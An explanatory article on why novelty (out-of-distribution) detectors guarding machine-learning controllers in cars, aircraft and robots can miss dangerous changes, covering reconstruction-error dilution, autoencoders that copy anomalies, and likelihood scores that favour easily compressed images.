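# Why novelty detectors can miss the changes that make a situation dangerous

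## What a novelty detector does and why its alarms are trusted

A novelty detector is a program that monitors the inputs to a machine-learning system and raises an alarm when they look unlike the system's training data. In a typical example, a car steers by camera using a network trained on recorded drives. The recordings cannot cover every road, so the detector compares each new camera frame with the recorded ones and flags it if it looks unlike them. The car can then slow down or hand control to a person. Engineers have also built novelty detectors for mobile robots, aircraft landing systems and oil pipelines. The task is also called anomaly detection, outlier detection or out-of-distribution detection.

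The controller is the learned policy or model whose actions the detector should make safer; in the car, it is the steering network. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. The boundary between the two is not sharp. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened a set of small photographs in steps, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. It is hard to say at which step the photographs left the distribution. On the strictest reading, only the training examples are certainly inside it.

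### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector gives each input a numerical score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The method can be simple. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) monitored a program that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. They measured four properties of every training image (brightness, saturation, the irregularity of the pixel values and the amount of edges) and found the range of each property that covers nearly all the images. The detector rejects a new image if it falls outside the range for any of the four.

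Many detectors use a learned model instead. One such model, the autoencoder, is a pair of neural networks. The first compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and the second rebuilds the image from that list. Engineers train the autoencoder only on ordinary images, so it should copy those well and strange ones badly. The score is the reconstruction error, which is the difference between the image and its copy, usually calculated as the squared difference averaged over all pixels.

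A generative model learns which inputs are probable. The models discussed here assign each new input a probability density, called its likelihood, and the detector treats a low likelihood as a sign of novelty. Researchers often report likelihood in bits per dimension, roughly the storage each pixel value would need under a code built on the model, so less probable inputs need more bits.

Lowering the threshold catches more of the inputs that should raise an alarm, but it also produces more false alarms. Recall is the share of inputs that should raise an alarm that the detector catches. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that raise an alarm. Both measures depend on which inputs are classed as needing an alarm.

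Suppose a test set has 1,000 harmless frames of ordinary driving and 100 frames containing an object that never appeared in training. The detector raises an alarm on 10 of the ordinary frames and 60 of the frames with new objects. If the goal is to catch novel inputs, its recall is 60% and its false alarm rate is 1%. Now suppose that only 20 of the 100 objects were in the car's path, and that the detector caught 5 of those. If the goal is to catch hazards, the same detector has a recall of 25%. Its false alarm rate rises to 6%, because the other 80 frames with new objects now count as harmless and 55 of them set off the alarm.

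To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. "Positive" again needs care, because it may mean novel, wrongly classified, or dangerous. A high AUROC also does not show that a detector is fit for safety work. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that missing few OOD inputs matters more in a safety-critical system than a high AUROC. They add that too many false alarms slow the system down and make operators trust it less.

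### From oil pipelines to safety cases

The case for guarding a neural network with a model of its input data goes back to the early 1990s. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Bishop (1994) addressed the difficulty companies had in demonstrating that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use. Bishop identified novel inputs as an important potential source of errors, proposed a way to measure novelty, and tried it on a network that monitored the flow of oil in pipelines. A density model suits this task because it estimates how densely the training inputs cover each region of the input space. Where coverage is sparse, the network's output is based on little data.

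A year later, in *Neural Networks* (1995), Bishop described the common view that such networks were unsuitable for safety-critical systems, and set out a different safeguard, the reject option. A classifier gives each possible class a probability. If the highest probability falls below a threshold, the program passes the case, such as a doubtful medical scan, to a human expert instead of classifying it. The reject option deals with inputs for which known classes overlap, but it is a poor guard against inputs far from all the training data, because the class probabilities there are unreliable and may still be high.

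Novelty detection is now regularly used in safety assurance, the process of building and checking the evidence that a system is acceptably safe. This process usually produces a safety case, a structured argument supported by documents, which holds only for a stated operating domain, such as particular roads, weather and speeds. According to a review by Hodge and colleagues, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection can expose gaps in the training data, help test a model before release, and then run alongside the deployed system. An alarm during deployment may call a human operator or start a fallback with reduced performance. It may also lead engineers to retrain the model and revise the safety case. Hodge and colleagues ask for numerical requirements, such as a maximum false positive rate at a given true positive rate, rather than a general call for robustness.

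In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is among the authorities that stress OOD monitoring. Dario and colleagues place an OOD monitor between two others, one that checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude lie within the approved approach and one that examines the network's internal activity for signs of an error. The network, which finds the runway, made mistakes on about 20% of 2,212 ordinary test images. Together, the three monitors rejected roughly half of those mistakes, but they also rejected correct results on 31% of all the images. The researchers judge that loss of availability too great for deployment.

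According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), EASA's guidance distinguishes three things to monitor: the input, the output, and the network's internal representation of the situation. The paper argues that only the internal representation still lacks a monitor. An image can look valid at the pixel level and produce a confident answer even when the network has failed to pick up the features it relies on.

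### Novelty and hazard

A hazard is a condition that could lead the monitored system to cause harm, and its seriousness depends on the probability and severity of that harm. A hazard-relevant feature is a part of the input whose change alters either one. Neither definition mentions the training data. An input can therefore be novel or familiar, and dangerous or harmless, in any combination:

| | Harmless | Dangerous |
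|---|---|---|
| Familiar | A clear motorway in daylight with steady traffic, like thousands of the recorded drives | A child steps out between parked cars; the recordings hold many such scenes, but the controller brakes late |
| Novel | Carnival decorations cover the buildings along a street; road and traffic are as usual | A mattress lies across the lane; no recording contains one, and the controller drives on |

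A novelty detector is designed to flag the cases in the bottom row of this table. Only one of them, the mattress, is also in the right-hand column, the column that matters to someone responsible for safety.

Safety engineers know that novel and unsafe are different things, though publications often blur them. Hodge and colleagues complain that some authors judge how safely a detector will operate by its recall or accuracy, and so "conflate safe/unsafe with ID/OoD" (in-distribution/out-of-distribution). They repeat an example of harmless novelty from earlier robotics research, in which a robot learns to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings and then enters one with a black ceiling. Neural networks often become highly uncertain when this happens, though the ceiling's color doesn't matter to the task.

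A milder form of the mismatch concerns model errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that the field defines an unsafe input either as one outside the training distribution or as one the model gets wrong. Guérin and colleagues identify the inputs on which these definitions disagree. The model may handle an unfamiliar input correctly, so that the alarm reduces availability without preventing an error. It may also fail on an input much like its training data, and then the detector raises no alarm.

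Not every error is a hazard. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, use the example of a car that must halt at stop signs. Their safety calculation counts cases where the sign recogniser misses a stop sign and gives no warning, because the car may then cross the junction without stopping. It leaves out cases where the recogniser reports a stop sign that isn't there, although these are also errors.

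### The safety argument in four premises

If novelty and hazard are separate, trust in a novelty alarm needs an argument to connect them. It has four premises:

- A. The system is safe on inputs like its training data.
- B. The inputs on which it would do harm are unlike that data.
- C. The score rises when an input differs in the respect that causes harm.
- D. The alarm comes early enough for a safe fallback.

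If the controller would do harm on some input, then by B that input is unlike the training data, by C its score rises above the threshold, and by D something safer takes over in time. On all other inputs, A justifies leaving the controller in charge. C has to include the threshold because a score that rises but stays below it doesn't trigger a takeover.

Read without exceptions, A and B are the same claim turned round. In practice A is a statement about a rate, and then they come apart. The stop-sign example makes this visible. Kläs and colleagues set a target: the probability of overlooking a stop sign without a warning must stay below 0.002. Apart from a separate allowance for failures that other run-time checks catch, they bound that probability by

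p_in × (1 − p_out) + p_out × (1 − d)

Here p_in is the failure rate in tests inside the intended scope (public streets in Germany), p_out is the chance that the car is used outside that scope, and d is the share of out-of-scope cases that a detector catches. The calculation counts every undetected out-of-scope case as a failure, because nobody can test a representative sample of all conditions outside the scope. If p_out is 0.0005 and there is no detector, p_in can be at most about 0.0015. A recogniser that just meets this target is safe on familiar inputs in the sense of A, yet up to three quarters of its permitted failures happen on German streets, where a novelty detector is not meant to raise an alarm.

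The same calculation shows how much a detector can reduce the out-of-scope term. A GPS check that the car is still in Germany might cover half of the out-of-scope cases and catch 99% of that half, which makes d equal to 0.495 and cuts the term from 0.0005 to about 0.00025. For more advanced detectors, such as those that learn a boundary around the training data, Kläs and colleagues consider it questionable to enter any value for d. Engineers can measure these detectors' false alarm rate on in-scope data, but they can't measure absolute recall of out-of-scope inputs because they have no representative sample. The paper still recommends using these detectors as a last line of defence, without counting them in the calculation.

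Premise D concerns lead time, the time between an alarm and the harm it should help prevent. The usual fallbacks, listed in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021), are a less capable but safe system, a human operator, or a fail-safe mode, and all of them take time. *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* (Richter and Roy, 2017) gives the most confident version of the whole argument. In familiar surroundings, its robot steered by neural network and drove 50% faster than a safe baseline policy. When an autoencoder detected something new, the robot returned to the cautious behaviour. Richter and Roy concluded that such a system could go into arbitrary environments "without concern for whether it has received the appropriate training".

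With the usual scores, C is the most doubtful premise. Reconstruction error gives every pixel the same weight, and likelihood depends heavily on how easily an input compresses. Neither calculation includes the controller or any measure of harm. Both depend on salience, which is how much of the raw signal a feature takes up through its size, contrast or texture, regardless of its importance. A new billboard that fills a fifth of the camera frame can therefore affect the scores more than a cable hanging across the lane at windscreen height, which covers only a few dozen pixels.

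One of the earliest tests of a novelty detector went well, so the reasons to doubt such detectors are not obvious. In *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* (1992), Pomerleau used about three minutes of human driving to train a small network to steer a test vehicle from images of 30 by 32 pixels. The network was also trained to reconstruct its input image. On a quarter-mile stretch that began as a single-lane path and became a two-lane street, the reconstruction error closely followed the steering error, with a correlation of 0.92. The vehicle used the reconstruction error to set its speed and to choose between networks for different kinds of road.

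The result is strong, but it comes from one stretch of road where the main novelty was an extra lane, a change that was both large in the image and decisive for steering. The design also helped, because the network reconstructed the image from the same few internal units that produced the steering command, which tied the score to the features the controller used. Pomerleau noted a drawback, which is that those units must also encode irrelevant features. Giving reconstruction its own units would be one remedy, but Pomerleau left open whether the error would then still predict steering mistakes. Many later detectors separate the two completely, using an autoencoder that shares only its input with the controller.

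## Reconstruction error gives every pixel an equal vote

When an autoencoder shares only its input with the controller, its training doesn't depend on what the controller does. Reconstruction error can miss a dangerous change because averaging over all pixels makes the change's contribution too small to notice, because the model never reconstructed the affected object, or because the model reconstructs the change along with everything else.

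### Training and scoring an autoencoder

An image with n pixels is a list of n numbers, x₁ to xₙ. The compressing network, or encoder, shortens this list to a code, and the rebuilding network, or decoder, turns the code into the copy, x̂₁ to x̂ₙ. The code, called the bottleneck, is too short to store every pixel separately, so the networks have to rely on regularities in the training images.

Training starts with random weights. The program copies a batch of ordinary images and calculates the mean squared error of each copy:

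MSE = (1/n) × [(x₁ − x̂₁)² + (x₂ − x̂₂)² + … + (xₙ − x̂ₙ)²]

It then adjusts the weights of both networks slightly to lower the average error, and repeats this many times. When training ends, the engineers freeze the weights and use the same formula to compute the alarm score for new images.

The threshold has to come from ordinary images too. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) applies the method to pictures of galaxies and leaves the training images out of the scoring, because the network reconstructs them better than new ones. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold for its tests on handwritten digits at the 95th percentile of the scores of normal images, so about one normal image in twenty raises an alarm.

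In the formula each pixel has the weight 1/n, whatever it shows. Goodge, Hooi and colleagues (2022) explain in *ARES* that this amounts to assuming that every pixel's error comes from the same bell curve, with the same spread, in every image. Apart from constants, the squared error is the negative log-likelihood of the copying errors under that assumption. Real errors don't fit it. Goodge and colleagues trained an autoencoder on all ten digits of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and found that an error of 0.06 was high for a 1 or a 9 but low for a 2 or an 8. A single threshold is therefore too strict for some ordinary images and too lax for others. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors that monitor learned agents, also warns against reading reconstruction error as a calibrated probability that something is abnormal.

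### Small changes disappear in the average

Suppose a video game frame has 84 by 84 pixels, or 7,056 in total, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A white ball covers four pixels of the black background. If the copy leaves out the ball, those four pixels are each off by 1.0 and add 4 × 1² / 7,056, or about 0.0006, to the mean squared error. If the whole frame becomes brighter by 0.05 and the copy doesn't, every pixel is off by 0.05, which adds 0.05², or 0.0025. The brightness change adds over four times as much error as the missing ball, even though a player can ignore the change in brightness but will lose the point without seeing the ball.

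In general, k pixels that are each off by Δ add kΔ²/n to the reconstruction error. The ball would have to cover 18 pixels to add as much error as the brightness shift. Squaring increases the ball's share of the error because it gives extra weight to large differences. With absolute differences, the shift would outweigh the ball by 88 to 1. The same proportions can arise with debris far down a road or a small lesion in a medical scan.

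Whether an extra 0.0006 goes undetected depends on how much the error varies between ordinary frames. If every ordinary frame scored 0.0010, a threshold of 0.0013 would detect the ball every time. But if ordinary frames score anywhere from 0.0010 to 0.0030 because some are more cluttered, the threshold has to be near the top of that range, and a frame that rises from 0.0010 to 0.0016 raises no alarm. The spread can be even wider in real data. In the astronomy textbook's example, all the images are of galaxies, yet the largest error is about ten times the median of 0.0012.

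Goodge and colleagues propose a correction for this spread. Their score is the image's error minus the median error of the training images with the most similar codes. This helps in one of their examples, a factory whose sensors are active on weekdays and inactive at weekends. A little activity on a Sunday is abnormal but causes only a small error, which stands out when compared with the errors from other Sundays. Within a single image, though, the correction doesn't change the pixels' weights, so the ball still contributes 0.0006, less than a harmless brightness shift.

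An experiment with video models suggests that measuring error in pixels can make detection much less accurate. The IntPhys benchmark contains videos of physically possible and impossible events, and a model passes if its prediction error is higher for the impossible ones. Cosmos, a large video model, predicts compressed codes that its decoder can turn into pixels, so researchers can measure the error in either form. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) report in *IntPhys 2* that comparing pixels did no better than chance, while comparing codes was right about 85% of the time. Averaging over all the pixels probably diluted the error from the impossible event, although the decoder may have added errors of its own. On the harder benchmark that the paper introduces, Cosmos scored 49%, about chance, even when codes were compared.

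### When the model never draws the object

Dilution also affects training. Leaving the ball out of the copy adds only 0.0006 to the error, so training does little to correct the omission, and other details may fill the code before the ball is included.

This makes a frame with the ball missing score lower than an ordinary one. Suppose that the model never draws the ball and that the rest of the frame contributes an error of 0.0010. An ordinary frame scores 0.0016. A frame without the ball scores only 0.0010, because the model's copy, which has no ball, is now correct. A frame with the ball in an impossible place scores 0.0016, the same as an ordinary one. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because any threshold low enough to flag the missing ball also flags ordinary frames.

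A linear model keeps the directions in which the training images vary most. If overall brightness varies with a standard deviation of 0.05, the brightness direction has a variance of 7,056 × 0.05², or about 17.6. The variance from a ball that can appear anywhere is spread over thousands of directions, with no more than about 0.002 in each, so the model would store thousands of other patterns before it had captured the ball. A non-linear network could in principle store the ball's position in two numbers, but doing so would reduce the training error only slightly.

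World models provide evidence that this happens in practice. A world model is a network that predicts an agent's next observation from its past observations and actions, and developers use it as a simulator where the agent can practise. Many world models learn partly by reconstructing game frames. In *Drama*, Wang, Dusparic and colleagues (2024) built a small one with 7 million parameters. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break rows of coloured bricks, the frames it generated often lacked the ball. Its agent averaged 7 points, compared with 2 for random play and 30 for a human. A larger version, with twice as many filters in each layer of the autoencoder, drew the ball in most frames, and its agent scored significantly higher.

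In Pong, which also has a ball and paddles but no coloured bricks, the small model usually kept the ball. Whether the model keeps an object therefore depends on how much else in the picture needs space in the code, as well as on the object's size. Wang and colleagues say that this explanation still needs systematic analysis. Their comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the autoencoder, because the larger version had more capacity in the part that predicts the next frame too.

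Lu, Xia and colleagues (July 2026) studied other designs in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*. They reproduced five agents, froze their world models, and had an independently trained Pong player act inside each one. All five models produced visible errors, though not all of the same kind. In the examples shown, the ball vanishes in DreamerV3, and the player's paddle vanishes in DIAMOND. The ball and paddle interact in impossible ways in TWISTER, the ball reverses for no reason in Simulus, and STORM responds wrongly to the player's actions. Lu and colleagues treat these as representative failures that can recur across models, but they trained each agent only once.

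Their attempted fix gives better evidence about the role of pixel weights. They added a second error term to the training, averaged over the ball's pixels only. In the worked example, a missing ball adds 0.0006 to the ordinary error but would add 1.0 to this term before scaling. They trained each model with and without the term on the same recorded games, then trained new players entirely inside the frozen models and tested them in the real game, where scores run from −21 to 21. Adding the term raised the players' average score by 5.8 to 12.0 points in four of the five designs. STORM stayed at −21, probably because extra weight on the ball doesn't correct its faulty response to actions. The improvement supports the view that ordinary pixel error gives the ball too little weight. However, the best average was still −1.0, and the method works only if someone knows in advance that the ball matters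 and can mark its pixels.

The faulty frames in these two studies are predictions, so the model may have lost the ball when predicting the next code rather than when compressing the frame. In two other cases, the faulty frames are copies of frames the model received. In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoners are Implicit Planners*, Deac, Veličković and colleagues (2021) tried a pixel-reconstructing model on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The copies "completely ignored the foreground", and the model gave most game states the same code. Bordes and colleagues found that Cosmos dropped a rolling ball from its copies after a few frames, although the ball was still visible in the original video. They suggest that the ball's small size was the cause but call this speculative. The effect was weaker at a higher frame rate.

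The alarm can also reverse when a camera loses focus, because fine texture is hard to copy and an image without it can score as more normal than a sharp one. Yamaç and colleagues tested a variational autoencoder, an autoencoder whose training also pushes its codes towards a simple random distribution. It copied strongly blurred images with roughly one ninth of the error it made on clean ones. With blurred images as the positive cases, its average AUROC across seven blur settings was 0.133, which means the clean image usually got the higher novelty score.

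### When the model copies the anomaly

A model can also miss an anomaly because it reconstructs it too well. Training lowers the error on ordinary images but does not directly limit what else the network can reproduce. In *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove for linear models that some inputs have zero reconstruction error however far they are from the training data.

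The proof starts with principal component analysis (PCA), a linear method that keeps the d directions in which the data vary most. These directions span a flat subspace, and the copy of a point is the nearest point in that subspace. Let V be the matrix whose d columns are these directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, so that VᵀV is the identity matrix I. If the data are centred on zero and each point x is written as a row, its copy is x̂ = xVVᵀ.

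Now choose any d numbers, write them as a row c, and let a = cVᵀ. This is a point in the subspace, and its copy is

aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cIVᵀ = cVᵀ = a

When a point lies in the subspace, its copy equals the original, so the error is zero however far along the subspace the point lies. As the point moves outwards within the subspace from the edge of the region that the training points' copies occupy, its distance to every training point grows without limit. The error stays at zero because the score measures only how far the point lies from the subspace.

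A linear autoencoder has the same property because, at its optimum, it computes the same projection as PCA. Its encoder is VC, where C is some invertible matrix, and its decoder is C⁻¹Vᵀ, so their product is VCC⁻¹Vᵀ = VVᵀ.

Bouman and Heskes illustrate this with data on a diagonal line, where both coordinates are always equal. A linear autoencoder can store such a point as one number and copy it exactly. If the training points lie between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the point (1000, 1000) still has an error of zero. The point (0.5, 0.6) is close to the data, but its copy is (0.55, 0.55) and its error is 0.0025. The detector therefore ranks the nearby point as more anomalous than the distant one.

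If the training frames vary in brightness, a linear model learns to reproduce brightness changes, so the shift in the earlier calculation adds nothing to the score. That removes a false alarm, but the model would also reproduce a dangerous glare that brightens the whole frame evenly, as long as the pixel values stay in range.

Most autoencoders are non-linear, and the evidence about them comes mainly from experiments. Many use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Beyond the edge of the data, no further units switch on or off, so the network can behave like a linear one. Bouman and Heskes trained small networks on artificial two-dimensional data and found that they copied inputs in some areas well outside the training data almost perfectly, sometimes better than they copied many normal points. Networks with sigmoid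 units, whose output levels off for large inputs, mostly avoided this, but when the normal data formed two separate clusters, they produced a band of low error between the clusters.

The problem also appeared with images. Bouman and Heskes trained a convolutional autoencoder that compressed each image to two numbers, using the digits 4, 5 and 7. They searched the two-number codes, decoded each into an image and tested how well the network copied it. One of these images resembled none of the three digits, yet its error was about 600 times lower than the best-copied training digit's. A network trained on 0 and 1 produced a blend of the two with an error about 70 times lower than any training image's.

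These images came from a deliberate search, so they show that such failures exist but not how common they are. The failures also varied with the random starting weights and the choice of digits, and some regions of low error disappeared after one round of training and came back after the next. A detector can do well in tests and still have such a region. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for these regions before relying on a detector.

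Some failures appear without anyone searching for them. When Yamaç and colleagues repeated the test with real digits, they treated 4, 5 and 7 as normal and the other seven as anomalies. An ordinary handwritten 1 had a small reconstruction error because a model that can draw those three digits can also draw a 1. They also trained a plain autoencoder on sharp photographs and tested it on images degraded by noise, blur, rain or underwater conditions. It reconstructed strongly blurred photographs almost as accurately as clean ones. With the degraded images as the positive cases, its average AUROC across 16 settings was 0.504, which is practically chance.

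### The usual repairs

A narrower bottleneck prevents the network from passing every input straight through, but it may not stop a model from copying too much. The experiment with three digits used a code of just two numbers and still failed. Yamaç and colleagues improved the detector by widening that code to nine numbers, which raised the AUROC from 0.866 to 0.893. Results from the Breakout models suggest that a narrow code also makes omissions more likely.

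An artificial example by Yamaç and colleagues shows the two opposite failures. Normal points lie near two crossing lines, and anomalies lie in the plane between them. A linear model with a code of two numbers covers the whole plane, so it copies the anomalies as well as it copies the normal points, and its AUROC is 0.456. With a code of one number, it copies both badly, and the AUROC is 0.422. A non-linear model with a code of two numbers learns the two lines without the space between them and separates the groups perfectly, so the linear model's problem at that size is its linearity, not the size of its code.

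Other fixes keep the autoencoder but change how the program compares the image with its copy. Structural similarity compares the average brightness, the contrast and the pattern of light and dark in small overlapping windows. The program can also divide the image into patches and use the largest patch error instead of the average. The next table shows the results of both methods for the worked example, with the ball on a black or mid-grey background. Structural dissimilarity is one minus the average similarity, calculated with windows of 8 by 8 pixels and the usual constants. The patches are 7 by 7 pixels, and the ball fits inside one.

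| Score | Background | Ball missing from the copy | Whole frame brighter by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | Black | 0.0006 | 0.0025 |
| Mean squared error | Grey | 0.0001 | 0.0025 |
| Structural dissimilarity | Black | 0.014 | 0.96 |
| Structural dissimilarity | Grey | 0.013 | 0.0045 |
| Largest patch error | Black | 0.082 | 0.0025 |
| Largest patch error | Grey | 0.020 | 0.0025 |

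On a grey background, structural similarity gives the ball almost three times the weight of the brightness shift. On a black background it makes the problem much worse, giving the shift about 70 times the weight of the ball, because it measures brightness differences relative to the brightness already there, and next to black even a small shift is large. It is also sensitive to faint noise in flat areas. Its usefulness therefore depends on the background, which has no fixed relation to the danger.

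Scoring a frame by its largest patch error deals with dilution much better, but it causes more false alarms. If each of the frame's 144 patches had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding the threshold in an ordinary frame, about 13% of ordinary frames would raise an alarm. To bring that down to 1%, engineers would have to raise the threshold until the chance per patch was about 1 in 14,000. The threshold for the whole image would then depend on the patches that are hardest to copy, such as those with foliage or lettering. Bordes and colleagues face a similar choice between the average and the maximum over time. They average the prediction error over a video when they compare two nearly identical videos, but consider the maximum more meaningful for judging a single video.

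Neither of these scores helps when the model leaves the ball out of its reconstruction. With the patch score, an ordinary frame would have an error of 0.082 at the ball's position, and a frame without the ball would not. The ordinary frame would therefore score higher, by a much larger margin than with the average. If the model copies an anomaly exactly, all three scores are zero.

Memory modules, which Gong and colleagues proposed in 2019, restrict what the decoder can produce. The module stores a set of typical codes from the training images and replaces each new code with a mixture of the stored ones. The decoder should then turn a strange input into a familiar-looking image, which gives a large error. Bouman and Heskes accept that this can limit the copying of anomalies but report that it severely reduces the quality of the copies and complicates training. Poorer copies of ordinary images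 raise the background error and probably make it more variable, so small changes are easier to miss. The benefit can also be small. Yamaç and colleagues list results for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, where one class at a time is normal and the others are anomalies. The memory model's average AUROC is 0.585, compared with 0.583 for a variational autoencoder.

Yamaç and colleagues' remedy is to train the network on deliberately damaged images, so that it produces a copy close to the clean original and far from the damaged version. In the test with degraded photographs, this raised the average AUROC from 0.504 to 0.929. The result held for rain and underwater images, even though training included neither kind of damage. But these degradations affect much or all of the image, so the test is little evidence of how well the method detects a small object. The mathematical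 guarantee also covers only damage close to what the engineers chose to simulate.

*Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) sets the more general goal that the error should rise as the probability density of the training data falls. A detector that met this goal would flag the point at (1000, 1000). It would flag a frame with no ball only if such frames had low density, and density, like pixel error, does not measure danger.

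## Likelihood rewards inputs that are easy to compress

A likelihood-based detector judges an image by its likelihood, which depends on thousands of pixels, most of which usually show surfaces and backgrounds. If these are easy to predict, the image gets a high likelihood even when it contains something the model has hardly ever seen, so the detector can miss it.

### Log-likelihood as a code length

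Compression works by giving short codes to probable inputs and long codes to improbable ones. If a model assigns the probability p(x) to an image x, the ideal code length is −log₂ p(x) bits. An image with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes 10 bits, and each further halving of the probability adds one bit. Dividing the length by the number of pixel values gives the bits per dimension. (Pixel values come in whole steps, so the density per step can stand in for the probability.)

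A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Without compression, at 8 bits per value, it takes 24,576 bits. An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN++ predicts the values one after another, each from those before it, and the code length is the sum of their costs:

−log₂ p(x) = −[log₂ p(x₁) + log₂ p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log₂ p(x₃₀₇₂ | x₁, …, x₃₀₇₁)]

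As with reconstruction error, no value gets extra weight for showing something important.

Suppose an object appears in one of every million training images. A model that has learned this frequency correctly needs log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits, to encode the object's presence. Suppose also that the background of the same image is smoother than usual and takes 0.5 fewer bits per dimension to encode. Over 3,072 dimensions, that saves 1,536 bits. The image with the rare object then has a code 1,516 bits shorter than an ordinary image's, so the detector ranks it as more normal. A saving of only 0.0065 bits per dimension would be enough to cancel the 20 bits.

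The 20 bits cover only the object's presence, and the model may also predict the object's pixels badly. If the object covers 8 by 8 pixels, or 192 values, and each value takes 2 more bits than usual to encode, that adds 384 bits. The total of 404 bits is still about a quarter of what the smooth background saves. An object that never appeared in training could take many more bits, but training doesn't guarantee that it will. On a road, the object could be the mattress from the earlier example, and fog could supply the smooth background.

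### House numbers that score higher than the training photographs

Bishop's proposal of 1994 needed a good density model, and for a long time nobody could build one for photographs. Once researchers could, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested the proposal and found that it failed. Their main model was Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow is an invertible network f that turns an image into a list of numbers resembling random noise, and it gives an exact likelihood:

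log p(x) = log p_noise(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The first term is high when the resulting numbers are typical of the noise. The determinant in the second term measures how much the network stretches the space around the image.

Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Encoding unseen CIFAR-10 images took 3.464 bits per dimension on average, while encoding the house numbers took only 2.389, or about 3,300 fewer bits per image. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood, so the model rated the house numbers as more likely than images of the kind it was trained on. A Glow model trained on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, likewise gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothing. PixelCNN and variational autoencoders behaved in the same way.

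A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave a higher likelihood to house numbers from the SVHN dataset, but the effect did not occur when the datasets were swapped. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models changed almost nothing, and stopping the training early would not have helped, because SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout training. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

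Nalisnick and colleagues traced part of the effect to variance. The house-number images in SVHN have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them, so SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. For a simplified version of Glow that stretches space equally everywhere, they approximated the difference in average log-likelihood from the two variances. The approximation gave SVHN the higher average log-likelihood whatever weights the network had learned. It is accurate only near the average image, but it implies that moving all pixel values towards mid-grey should raise the likelihood. When they tested this, the likelihood rose for both sets of images.

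### Compressed size predicts likelihood

*Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (Serrà, Álvarez et al., 2019) compares the likelihoods that models trained on CIFAR-10 assigned to twelve sets of images. Blank images had the highest likelihoods, followed by handwritten characters and clothing on black backgrounds. Colourful traffic signs were near the bottom, and random noise had the lowest.

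They then varied complexity directly. They divided images of random noise into square blocks, replaced each block with its average colour, and enlarged the result to the original size. The blocks were 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 pixels wide, so the images ranged from pure noise to a single colour. The log-likelihood rose with each increase in block size, although none of the images resembled a photograph. The experiment doesn't isolate complexity completely, because a block 16 pixels wide averages 256 random values, so the larger blocks all come out close to mid-grey, which raises the likelihood by itself. But the blank images in the main comparison had random colours and still scored highest, so closeness to grey can't be the only cause.

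Serrà and colleagues measured each image's complexity by its size after lossless compression. This size correlated with log-likelihood at between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10, depending on the model and the compression format, and at about −0.77 for models trained on images of clothing. The comparison included two extremes, blank images and pure noise, which probably strengthen these correlations.

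With novel images as the positive cases, Glow's AUROC was 0.083 for SVHN and 0.024 for blank images. A detector that ignored the model and flagged images with large PNG files would have scored 0.077 and 0.000, nearly the same. The result for blank images is more worrying for a car, because a bag over the lens or strong glare can produce an almost uniform frame, which a likelihood detector would probably rank as more normal than everyday traffic.

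### Three explanations

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) attribute the failure to local pixel correlations in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*. They examined flows made of coupling layers, which each predict one part of the image from the rest, often in a checkerboard pattern. The likelihood is high when these predictions are accurate. In a smooth image a pixel resembles its neighbours, so a flow trained only on clothing can also predict the pixels of a handwritten digit. The predictions stayed accurate even when each layer predicted half the image from the other half, because an earlier layer had encoded information about one half in the other and the next layer decoded it.

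If local correlations are the cause, an architecture that makes them harder to use should improve detection. Kirichenko and colleagues tried this by narrowing the networks that make the predictions. A flow trained on clothing then correctly gave digits a lower likelihood than clothing. A flow trained on celebrity faces also improved, but it still gave house numbers a slightly higher likelihood than faces.

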